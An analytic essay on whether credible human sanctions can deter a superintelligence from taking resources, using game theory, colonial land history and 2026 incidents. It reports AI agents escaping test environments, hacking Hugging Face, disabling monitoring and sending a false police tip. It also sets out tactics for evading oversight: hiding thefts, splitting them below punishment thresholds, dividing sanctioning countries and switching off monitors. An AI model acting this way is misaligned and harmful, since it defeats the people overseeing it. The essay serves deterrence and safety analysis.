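# Human bargaining leverage against a superintelligence that can take resources, and what credible sanctions change

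## The question, the parties and the terms

An AI that needs zinc can buy it from its owners or take it without paying. Among humans, the law mostly settles this choice, because police and courts can punish theft enough to outweigh the gain. It is harder to predict what a superintelligence would do if its goals gave no weight to human welfare. A superintelligence is an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans in nearly every domain. Economists and philosophers have begun to study this case with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. Their answers depend largely on whether humans can punish the AI for taking resources.

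The zinc example comes from *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* by the economist Henry Thompson (2026). The AI in his example is trying to make as many paperclips as it can, and zinc matters to it only as an input. It can buy zinc at the market price, giving up cash, effort or computing power, or it can steal the zinc and keep what it would have given up. Saying that an AI "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats preferences as a summary of what AI systems reliably do, which is enough for the arguments.

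### Why an AI would want what humans own

The argument applies to goals other than the stock example of making paperclips. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks, so it would judge these methods, like any others, by whether they help it win.

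Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized from examples like this to the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. These aims include acquiring resources, staying in existence and improving technology. Even an AI with a small goal can keep using resources. Bostrom considers one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can spend further resources checking the count repeatedly. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the AI can get the resources without giving anything up and has no better use for them, it keeps checking. Bostrom adds that an AI that can't easily get and use resources may not find expansion worthwhile, and that the presence of powerful rivals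 complicates the analysis in ways he did not claim to understand.

Mohseni calls an AI's goals insatiable if, as its capability grows, the value it places on an extra unit of resources rises without limit relative to the value humans place on that unit. He treats this as a premise that could be false. Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2024) *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives two reasons to expect something like it. The first is commercial. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it a failure and build another. The second is that training may leave an AI with a hundred strange preferences that nobody chose. At least one of them would probably be open-ended, and one is enough. The commercial argument seems weaker here, because it explains why firms want AIs that persist at hard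 problems, and an AI could do that without wanting the whole output of the Sun.

Several philosophers dispute the inference that an AI will pursue resources because they are useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The usefulness of resources to an AI therefore does not establish that it will seize them regardless of the harm to others. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis, drawing an agent's desires at random. He found biases, including ones towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's desires, but he does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

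Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He also starts from randomly drawn goals, and he finds that power is useful across them in a precise sense. But without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't rank its options by how much power they give, and then the thesis predicts nothing about what the agent will do. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence that humans cannot restrain would be such an agent, so the thesis is most useful in the case that matters here.

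Thorstad's bank example doesn't work if the AI has none of his scruples, and whether it has them depends on what "misaligned" means. Some of the writers Thorstad surveys use the word for goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, and others use it for unintended behaviour caused by a fault in the AI's objectives. On a broad reading, an AI that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thompson uses a much stricter definition, in which the AI gives human welfare zero weight. Mohseni uses a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the human payoff counts in the AI's own payoff, and Thompson's case is at 0.

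Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence could give human welfare zero weight. The thesis claims only that such an AI is possible, and Thorstad doubts that it is likely. He notes that language models show considerable moral understanding, and reports that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act with real power. Still, nobody has shown that training is likely to produce zero weight, which is best read as a worst case assumed in the bargaining models to see what follows.

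### Sanctions, leverage and two standards of loss

Omohundro lists ways an AI system that wants resources could get them from others, ranging from trade through manipulation and theft to murder. He compares the chess robot to a human sociopath and observes that laws and enforcement usually keep sociopaths from doing harm. He advises giving AI systems cooperative goals and also building a legal and enforcement structure around them.

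Enforcement works through *sanctions*, which are losses that one party imposes on another for something the other did, such as a parking fine. For an AI, Thompson mentions fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access and forfeiture of a bond the AI posted for good behaviour. Mohseni also counts customers leaving and developers retiring a system.

A *credible sanction* is one that the threatener can carry out and would prefer to carry out once the offence has happened. Suppose a corner shop warns that it will sue anyone who steals a chocolate bar. It can sue, but a lawyer costs far more than the chocolate, so a thief who knows this has little to fear. A threat to ban the thief from the shop is milder but much more believable, because a ban costs the shop almost nothing.

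*Leverage* is anything that makes the AI worse off if it treats humans badly, and it has two sources. Humans have the first kind while the AI needs their labour, institutions or infrastructure. Similarly, the only electrician who understands an old theatre's wiring can hold out for decent pay without threatening anybody. Humans have the second kind, which includes credible sanctions, while they can harm the AI's interests. A hotel guest has this kind of leverage, because even a guest who is easily replaced can write a damaging review.

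There are two standards for judging how well humans do in a bargain, and much of the dispute in the literature comes from confusing them. The *pre-AI baseline* is the welfare humans had before the AI existed. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. For example, a fisherman earns 100 a day from a lake, so his baseline is 100. A company then arrives with trawlers, which will leave him enough fish to earn only 40 if he and the company reach no agreement, so his disagreement point is 40. The company offers him 55 a day to work on its boats. He accepts because 55 is more than 40, but he earns 45 less than he did before the company came.

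Nobody in that story breaks a promise or uses force against the fisherman, and both sides prefer the deal to no deal. Mohseni builds on the bargaining theory of the mathematician John Nash, in which a party can count only on its disagreement point, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The theory doesn't require that point to match what the party had before the two sides met.

### Solving a game from its last move

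Game theorists use *backward induction* to find out whether a threat will work. They work out what the last player would do in each situation that could arise, then what the player before would choose, knowing this. Suppose a town has one café and a newcomer is deciding whether to open a second. If the newcomer opens, the old café decides whether to start a price war or to keep its prices and share the customers. The yearly profits, in thousands, are as follows.

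| What happens | Newcomer | Old café |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer stays out | 0 | 100 |
| It opens and the old café starts a price war | −20 | 10 |
| It opens and the old café shares the customers | 30 | 50 |

The old café wants to keep its 100, so it announces that it will fight a price war if a newcomer opens. But it decides whether to fight only after the newcomer has opened. By then a price war would bring it 10 and sharing would bring it 50, so it shares. The newcomer can work this out in advance. It expects 30 from opening and 0 from staying out, so it opens. Making the price war more painful for the newcomer would change nothing, because the old café would still choose to share.

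Now suppose the old café has found a cheaper supplier and would earn 60 in a price war. It would then fight, since 60 is more than 50. The newcomer would get −20 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it stays out. A credible threat can therefore succeed without anyone carrying it out. Thompson uses the same method to solve his game between the AI and the owners of the zinc.

The café game happens once. Where the parties meet again and again, the result also depends on patience, which economists measure with a *discount factor*, written δ. It is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next period relative to this one. Someone who is indifferent between 90 euros today and 100 euros a year from now has a yearly δ of 0.9. A payment of 10 every year, starting now and never ending, is worth

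10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

to that party today. With δ = 0.9 the stream is worth 100, and with δ = 0.5 it is worth 20. Offered a choice between the stream and a single payment of 60, the patient party takes the stream and the impatient one takes the 60. An AI that can take everything now, or a part every year, faces a choice of the same form.

### Three answers

Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that a superintelligence that doesn't care about humans will take what it wants if it can. Bostrom argued in 2012 that such an AI would turn on humans as soon as it expected destroying them to serve its goal better than cooperating, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he called existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome. Yudkowsky adds that humans cannot rely on being spared because they need very little. He compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight, about 4.5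 ten-billionths of the Sun's output, to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault has no reason to give.

Thompson holds that the AI's own incentives restrain it even when nobody can punish it. Humans may be able to leave for a rival AI, a single dominant AI has a stake in what humans will produce later, and no AI can steal what humans have not yet made. He argues that the worst outcome occurs only if sanctions, exit and the AI's patience all fail at once.

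Mohseni holds that leverage keeps humans at or above their pre-AI baseline when the AI does not care about them. Humans lose that leverage when the AI no longer needs them and they can no longer harm it enough, and then only the AI's care for them protects them.

Bostrom has since argued, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that for people alive today even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because a superintelligence that went well could extend their lives enormously. In his simplest model, launching one raises average remaining life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%. His argument is about whether to build a superintelligence, and one that is indifferent to humans would be no safer to live with even if he is right.

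Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Thompson asks whether humans avoid the worst outcomes and Mohseni asks whether they are as well off as before. An AI that took a large share of human output every year and left people just enough to keep working would pass Thompson's test and fail Mohseni's.

Thompson and Yudkowsky have a more basic disagreement about what humans are worth to the AI. Thompson's restraints work only if human output is worth preserving or paying for. Yudkowsky replies that the land and sunlight people live on may be worth more to the AI than anything people could produce with them. He notes that horses went to the glue factory after cars arrived because it did not always pay to feed them. The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly argues that the AI will gain by trading with humans if they already have guarantees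 that protect their property, but that without those guarantees, the gains from trade add no security.

The question requires comparing human welfare when humans can credibly sanction the AI with human welfare when they cannot, with the AI equally indifferent to them in both cases. Thompson ranks the outcomes without quantifying them, and he puts human welfare highest where humans can enforce their own rules. Mohseni's model has a formula for human welfare, so it can also give the distance from the pre-AI baseline. In Thompson's account, however, the two cases differ in the AI's strength as well as in human policy, because humans lose the power to punish the AI when it becomes strong enough to evade or undo anything a government tries.

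## How a credible sanction makes trade cheaper than theft

The old café's threat failed because a price war would have earned it less than sharing its customers. Thompson's benchmark game has the same structure. An AI that wants zinc takes the newcomer's role, and the humans who own the zinc take the old café's. After a theft, the humans have to decide whether punishing the AI is worth what they would lose by doing so.

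The AI in this game has intermediate strength. It can't evade or undo a sanction, but humans can't remove its ability to steal, so they have to give it a reason not to. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, the humans either do nothing or pay to punish it through their government. The table gives Thompson's symbols for the payoffs, with example numbers added.

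| What happens | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | E_a = 1 | E_h = 5 |
| The AI steals and the humans do nothing | S_a = 10 | −H_h = −8 |
| The AI steals and the humans punish it | −P_a = −5 | −C_h = −3 |

H_h is the harm humans suffer when they lose the zinc without payment. C_h is what they give up to take the zinc back and impose the sanction. Thompson assumes that S_a > E_a > −P_a, so the AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. Humans always do best when the AI trades, but the outcome depends on whether H_h or C_h is larger, and either can be.

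The humans move last, so the AI's choice depends on what it expects them to do. After a theft, they lose C_h if they punish the AI and H_h, the harm of the theft, if they don't. If H_h is greater than C_h, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc, because trade gives it E_a and a punished theft gives it −P_a. If C_h is greater than H_h, the AI expects no punishment and steals, because an unpunished theft gives it S_a, which is more than E_a.

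In the example, humans would lose 8 by ignoring a theft and 3 by punishing it, so they would punish. The AI would therefore get −5 from stealing but 1 from buying, so it buys, and humans end up with 5. Humans don't have to carry out the sanction or lose the 3, but the threat still deprives the AI of the 9 it would have gained by stealing freely. The game leaves out what humans spend on courts and monitoring to keep the threat credible, which they must spend whether or not anyone steals.

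Now suppose the AI runs part of the power grid, and punishing it would cause blackouts that raise C_h to 9. Humans would rather lose 8 than 9, so they do nothing, and the AI steals. Humans get −8 instead of 5. As in the café game, a harsher penalty would not change the outcome.

Thompson concludes that an AI will reach more of its final goal, whatever that is, by using the cheapest means, so he suggests adding economizing to the list of aims that AIs with very different goals would share. A credible sanction makes trade the cheapest means. He applies this to AIs that want chips, labour or political power, to AIs that use fraud or blackmail, and to pollution, which he treats as taking environmental resources without paying for them. Political power seems a harder case than zinc, because an AI that stole enough of it could stop humans from punishing the theft.

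### When humans can't get the zinc back

The example relies on humans recovering what the AI took. If the AI has already made the zinc into paperclips, the humans lose 8 whatever they do. If punishing the AI would still make them lose another 3, their total loss would be 11, so in a game played once they would not punish the theft.

Repetition can restore the threat. As an extension of Thompson's game, suppose that the AI chooses again every year. If humans punish each theft, it expects them to go on doing so and trades from then on. If they ever let one pass, it steals every year. Punishing costs humans 3 now and leaves them 13 better off in each later year, since they get 5 instead of −8. It is worthwhile if

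13δ / (1 − δ) > 3,

which holds whenever their discount factor δ is above 3/16, or about 0.19. Even very impatient humans would punish. But they do it for the sake of later years, so this reasoning gives no protection against a single theft that leaves them with nothing further to protect.

### The chance of catching the thief

Thompson's humans notice every theft and know who committed it. Dropping that assumption is a further extension of his model. Let q be the chance that humans detect a theft and trace it to the AI. A theft then brings the AI −P_a with probability q and S_a otherwise. An AI that cares only about its average payoff trades if

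E_a > (1 − q)S_a − qP_a,

which rearranges to

q > (S_a − E_a) / (S_a + P_a).

With the example's numbers, the threshold is 9/15, or 0.6. Human welfare drops abruptly below it. If humans catch 65% of thefts, the AI expects 0.25 from stealing and 1 from buying, so it buys, and humans get 5. If they catch 55%, the AI expects 1.75 from stealing, so it steals, and humans get −5.25 on average, even though they punish more than half the thefts.

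Humans can lower the detection rate needed to deter theft by raising the penalty. If P_a is 35 instead of 5, they need to catch only 20% of thefts. Better terms of trade also lower the required rate. With the penalty at 5, it would fall to 40% if the AI gained 4 from buying instead of 1. A larger prize raises the required rate. Deterring a theft worth 100 to the AI requires a detection rate of about 94%, and a theft that gave it lasting control over humans would presumably be worth far more than 100.

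Penalties can make up for only so much, because humans can take from an AI only what they can reach, and a harsher sanction may also hurt humans more. If a penalty of 35 means shutting down a system that hospitals rely on, C_h might rise above H_h, and the threat would no longer deter the AI. Detection is the part of the model that greater intelligence is most likely to undermine, since a more capable AI should be better at hiding what it does. Even if humans eventually discover a theft, the AI will have had time to use what it took.

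### Thefts too small to punish

If humans lose 2 units from a theft and would lose 3 by punishing it, they won't punish it. Thompson accepts this. Societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would take too many resources, and he expects humans to tolerate some offences by AIs for the same reason.

Leaving small thefts unpunished is reasonable when they are occasional, but less so when the thief plans around it. If humans would punish an AI for one theft with a harm of 8, it can instead commit four thefts with a harm of 2 each. The total harm is the same, but no single theft is worth punishing. A hundred such thefts would do a total harm of 200.

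Humans can keep a running total of the harm. After the second theft it comes to 4, and if they can recover all of it in one action costing 3, they will act. The AI then goes unpunished only if it stops after one theft. Keeping a total requires tracing separate thefts to the same AI, which would be hard if it worked through thousands of accounts. Humans can also make punishment cheaper. If each sanction cost 0.5, only thefts that did less than 0.5 of harm would go unpunished.

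### Getting humans to punish together

Thompson treats humans as a single player, but in practice many people, firms or governments may have to act together, and the AI may have harmed only some of them. Political scientists have studied the same difficulty with human rulers. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models how citizens police their rights as a coordination problem, which their differences make hard to solve without central direction. He argues that limits on officials last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

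An AI could weaken sanctions by stealing from only one of the countries needed to impose them. In a simple example, countries A and B can punish the AI only if both take part, and each loses 3 by doing so. The AI steals zinc from A alone, and A loses 8. If both countries act, A recovers its zinc and each country loses only the 3. If A acts alone, it fails to recover the zinc and loses 11 in total. B loses nothing by staying out, so it stays out, and A, expecting this, does nothing either. The AI can give B even more reason to stay out by offering it a share of the zinc.

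B has a reason to help if it expects to be the next victim. Suppose the AI will steal 8 from B next year unless the two countries have shown that they punish together. B should give up 3 now to help if its discount factor is above 3/8. It also has to trust A to help in return, and both countries have to recognize the same acts as theft.

Clear rules may make that recognition easier. Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr (2023), in *Missing Discussions*, ask why the Islamic world did not develop the Western tradition of justifying institutional constraints on rulers. They argue that Islamic law covered much more of life than Western law, so citizens could more easily identify abuses of power and act together against them. This is a theory about history, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a detailed code for AIs would help governments coordinate. A code also covers only the offences its drafters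 thought of, and a superintelligence might find others.

### Removing the decision to punish

Humans can sometimes make a weak threat credible by acting before the theft. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can strengthen its position by giving up its freedom to back down. The old café, for instance, could have signed a contract to pay a neighbour 45 if it shared the town with a newcomer. Sharing would then have left it with 5 and a price war would have left it with 10, so it would have fought. A newcomer who knew about the contract would have stayed away, and the café would never have paid the 45.

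The same method works in the blackout example, where punishing costs 9 and theft costs 8. If the government has promised its allies 2 for every theft it leaves unpunished, inaction costs it 10, so it will punish. Countries A and B could similarly each place a deposit of 4 with a third party, which a country would lose if it refused to join a sanction. Joining would cost only 3. In both cases the commitment has to be hard to cancel, and the AI has to know about it in advance.

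Automatic penalties are more credible because nobody has to decide whether to impose them after a theft. A system might cut an AI's computing power whenever a warehouse's records showed missing zinc. It could respond to thefts too small for a court to bother with, but it would also respond to faulty records, so the operators would need a way to correct mistakes. If they can switch the penalty off, they may do so whenever it would hurt humans more than the theft did.

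If the AI has posted a bond for good behaviour, paying the forfeited money to its victims gives them a reason to pursue even small offences. If the harm is 2, acting costs 3 and the bond is 4, a victim who acts gains 1 instead of losing 2. But the victim can also gain by inventing a theft, and an AI that expected to lose its bond however it behaved would have no reason to behave well. So someone both sides trust has to hold the bond and judge the claims. All these arrangements fail if the AI can disable them, and a severe enough threat may give it a reason to attack first.

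### Raiding and trading in North America

European settlers and their governments faced a similar choice between buying land and taking it. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) uses an economic model to explain when they bought and when they fought. According to The American Conservative, the answer in the model depends on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Lower costs make either method more likely, as when one side gets better weapons for fighting or other tribes recognize a tribe's claim to the land under negotiation. No court had authority over both sides, so a tribe's main sanction was the damage it could do by fighting back.

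The legal scholar Eric Kades explains in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000) why fighting should be rare even between unequal sides. War destroys lives and property, so two sides that agree about who would win can both do better by making a deal. Neither side will accept a deal worse than what it expects from a war.

Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to each side and the settlers have a 70% chance of winning it in a war. The war would cost the settlers 40 and the tribe 20. The settlers expect 30 from fighting, so they would pay up to 70 for the land. The tribe expects 10 from fighting, so it would sell for anything more than 10. Now suppose an army fights for the settlers at other people's expense. The settlers' cost falls to zero, so they expect 70 from a war and will pay no more than 30 for the land. A deal is still possible, but on much worse terms for the tribe.

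The risk of war also rises, because a smaller mistake can now prevent a deal. If the tribe wrongly thinks it has a 60% chance of keeping the land, it will refuse any price below 40. Despite this mistake, the two sides could have agreed on a price between 40 and 70 before the army came, but afterwards no price suits both of them.

The historical pattern broadly fits this reasoning. Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles over time, and Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes journalist John Tierney's summary of their findings. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and after the army grew during the Civil War, the number of battles soared and treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the mostly peaceful period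 to about 1830. Access Genealogy separately counts 1,065 actions between regular troops and Indians from 1866 to 1891.

Tierney's summary attributes much of the change to the standing army the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to seize it for them, and army officers could advance their careers by fighting. *Reservations and Federal Power* similarly argues that the cost of war with the tribes fell so much after the Civil War that the government no longer needed treaties.

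The evidence for this explanation is imperfect. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871 partly because the House of Representatives objected to being bypassed, so the absence of later treaties doesn't reflect the cost of war alone. Militias could also be brutal. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) notes that the men who attacked a peaceful Cheyenne camp at Sand Creek in 1864 were largely local volunteers serving for 100 days. An army court of inquiry condemned the massacre.

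A case from further north suggests that a community's own rules can matter too. *Trade or raid* examines the Acadians, who were French settlers, and their Mi'kmaq neighbours around the Bay of Fundy in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Both communities had little government above them and made collective decisions by consensus, which kept the gains from violence low.

Kades accepts that the United States took little land by direct force, but he rejects a sharp division between raiding and trading. American negotiators used bluffs, fraud and threats to buy land. *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020), another game-theoretic study, also focuses on the violence and coercion that came before negotiations. Wood (1992) concluded in *The elasticity of force*, an earlier study of treaty prices, that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land. Counting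 treaties and battles misses this coercion because a sale made under threat counts as a treaty.

The tribes' ability to fight back restrained their opponents for a long time. In King Philip's War of the 1670s, they damaged or destroyed more than half the towns of Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of its men died in the fighting. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that buying land would cost less than fighting for it. Kades thinks that American threats to fight were generally not credible, because war remained expensive even as the balance of power shifted.

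The buyers also coordinated better than the sellers did. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could acquire land from the tribes. Settlers and land companies therefore could not bid against one another, and prices stayed low. Disease and the loss of game weakened the tribes further.

The AI in Thompson's game either pays the market price or steals, so the game has no equivalent of these forced sales. The American case suggests that a stronger party may instead pay just enough to avoid the trouble of taking what it wants. The newcomers acquired most of their land this way and ended up with title to almost every acre of the continent.

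## The sanctions humans can impose today

The humans in Thompson's game can impose an unspecified punishment that hurts the AI. In 2026, few real sanctions hurt an AI directly. Most take money or customers from the company that runs it.

Suppose a court fines a company a million dollars because its paperclip-making AI stole some zinc. The AI ends up with fewer paperclips only if the company responds by giving it less metal, computing power or freedom. If the company pays out of its profits and changes nothing, the AI's penalty P_a is zero, however large the fine. The fine may still push the company to build better safeguards, which can protect people for as long as the company controls the AI. But these safeguards work by confining the AI and give it no reason of its own to prefer trade.

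| Sanction | Who bears the loss at once | When the AI loses too |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The company and its customers | Its goal depends on that system running, and no other copy can take over |
| Less computing power or electricity | The data centre's owner and everyone who uses it | It can't find replacements elsewhere |
| No network access | The company, its customers and others on the same network | Its plans require reaching outside systems |
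| Fines, court orders and surrendered profits | The company and its investors | The company restricts or retrains it in response |

A company can stop a model that runs only on its own machines. If someone has copied the model, or the developer has released it publicly, stopping one copy leaves the others running. An AI that cares only about paperclips would mind losing a copy only to the extent that this meant fewer paperclips.

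Cutting computing power or electricity comes closest to penalising the AI itself, since an AI with almost any goal can do less with fewer chips. But humans have to know which machines the AI is using. A data centre also serves many other customers, so cutting its power raises C_h, as the blackouts did in the earlier example. Cutting network access also raises C_h, and it does little to an AI that already has what it needs on the machines it controls.

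### Two government actions in 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department showed how quickly a government can get a model withdrawn when the company complies. On June 12 it issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to its most advanced systems, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a few trusted US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first major use of US export-control law against AI models themselves rather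 than chips.

Officials were worried that military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. The order was not based on anything the models had done, so it was not a sanction on them. Anthropic lost business for 19 days and then began restoring access.

Even a complete stop of that length might matter little to an AI. Suppose an AI produces the same amount every day and humans halt it for 19 days. If its daily discount factor δ is 0.999, it loses 1 − 0.999¹⁹, or about 2%, of the discounted value of its expected output. If δ is 0.9, it loses about 86%. A temporary shutdown is therefore a weak sanction against a patient AI, unless humans can repeat it or make it permanent.

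California's suit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, responds to something AI systems did. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls.

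California has sued OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 parties whom it may name later. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI itself counted more than 80 times when it lost control of agents during testing. If a court treated 80 of these incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. A court could count many more violations, but the fixed penalty looks small for a company of OpenAI's size.

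A court order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would matter more, because it could limit what the agents can do. OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

The suit also shows that a government may risk its own revenue when it punishes an AI company. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a government that relied even more heavily on AI companies might not.

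### Detection and delay

With the payoffs used earlier, humans had to catch 60% of thefts to deter the AI. Nobody knows what share of incidents humans catch with AI systems in 2026, and a count of known incidents doesn't reveal it. If OpenAI noticed 80 escapes by its agents and missed 20, its detection rate is 80%. If it noticed the same 80 but missed 320, the rate is 20%.

The evidence on delay is better. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting the tip took two months, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*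 (2026). By comparison, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

These delays happened with systems that their developers were running themselves. A developer also has to act on what its monitoring picks up. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had left the test environment before the attack. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. An AI that can switch off the monitoring partly controls the detection rate, which the deterrence calculation treats as fixed.

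### Deciding whom to blame

Humans may notice an attack at once and still not know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this problem that RAND, an American research organization, ran four times in 2025. Across the four runs, 50 current and former officials, RAND analysts and outside researchers played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

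The players could not settle on a response before they knew who had attacked, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilize against further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They found some measures worth taking in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised.

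A version of Thompson's game with two suspects shows how this doubt weakens a threat. Suppose ignoring an attack costs humans 8, as before, and sanctioning the AI costs them 3 if the AI did it. If China did it, the same action costs them 20, because they have shared their defences with their attacker. Let p be the probability they give to the AI's guilt. They act only if

3p + 20(1 − p) < 8,

which requires p to be above 12/17, or about 71%. Humans who were 65% sure that the AI was guilty would do nothing. The AI could therefore escape punishment without hiding the attack or even removing most of the suspicion. It would only have to keep the chance that someone else did it above 29%.

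The players also lacked ways to act once they knew the source. Smith and colleagues report that the players rated the government's ability to shut down cyber-physical systems, such as robots and power controls, as poor. They wanted to be able to switch off particular systems without switching off all of them, which would require cooperation from the companies that make and run them, including some abroad. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

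In the second half of the exercise, the AI did not communicate, and the players wanted to know its motives. Sanctions require this knowledge more than purely defensive measures do, because humans have to know what the AI would hate to lose, and the AI has to know what will trigger the loss and what will end it. The exercise is evidence only about human decisions, since its designers scripted the AI's behaviour. The players also had two hours and no preparation, whereas a real government would have more staff and information.

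### Weapons of last resort

If an AI has spread around the world and no company can switch it off, governments would need much blunter tools. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

The most destructive sanction is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear warhead exploding in space that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then the damage to the AI would be uncertain, because a metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. The power grids that people depend on would probably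 be badly damaged. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, humans might do more damage to themselves than to the AI.

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Halting the routing of traffic between networks would require control of nearly all the main backbone providers, most of which are probably outside the United States. Vermeer considers it more manageable to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, because twelve organizations run its root servers and nine are headquartered in the United States. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than a thousand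 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. All these methods would badly disrupt finance, public safety and other services. At best they would contain the AI, and humans would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

The last option is to fight the AI with specialized AI. One version would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This would do less collateral damage, and the hunters could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines to run on. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they remain speculative. The restrictions needed to keep a hunter under human control may stop it from winning, and loosening them could create a second rogue AI.

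Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread globally. He does not cover local measures, such as cutting power to a single data centre. He urges governments to plan together before a crisis, but emphasizes preventing one most. He says that ways to deter or coerce an AI are probably also essential.

His findings still matter for deterrence, because a weapon can also serve as a threat. Suppose a pulse attack would lower humans' payoff by 1,000 in the units of Thompson's game. Threatening one would then not deter a theft that lowers their payoff by 8, or even 800. An AI that understood this could take a great deal from humans as long as it never threatened their survival. To deter ordinary theft, humans need sanctions that target particular systems and do little harm to humans themselves, and the players in RAND's exercise found that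 these were missing.

### Whether AI agents respond to penalties

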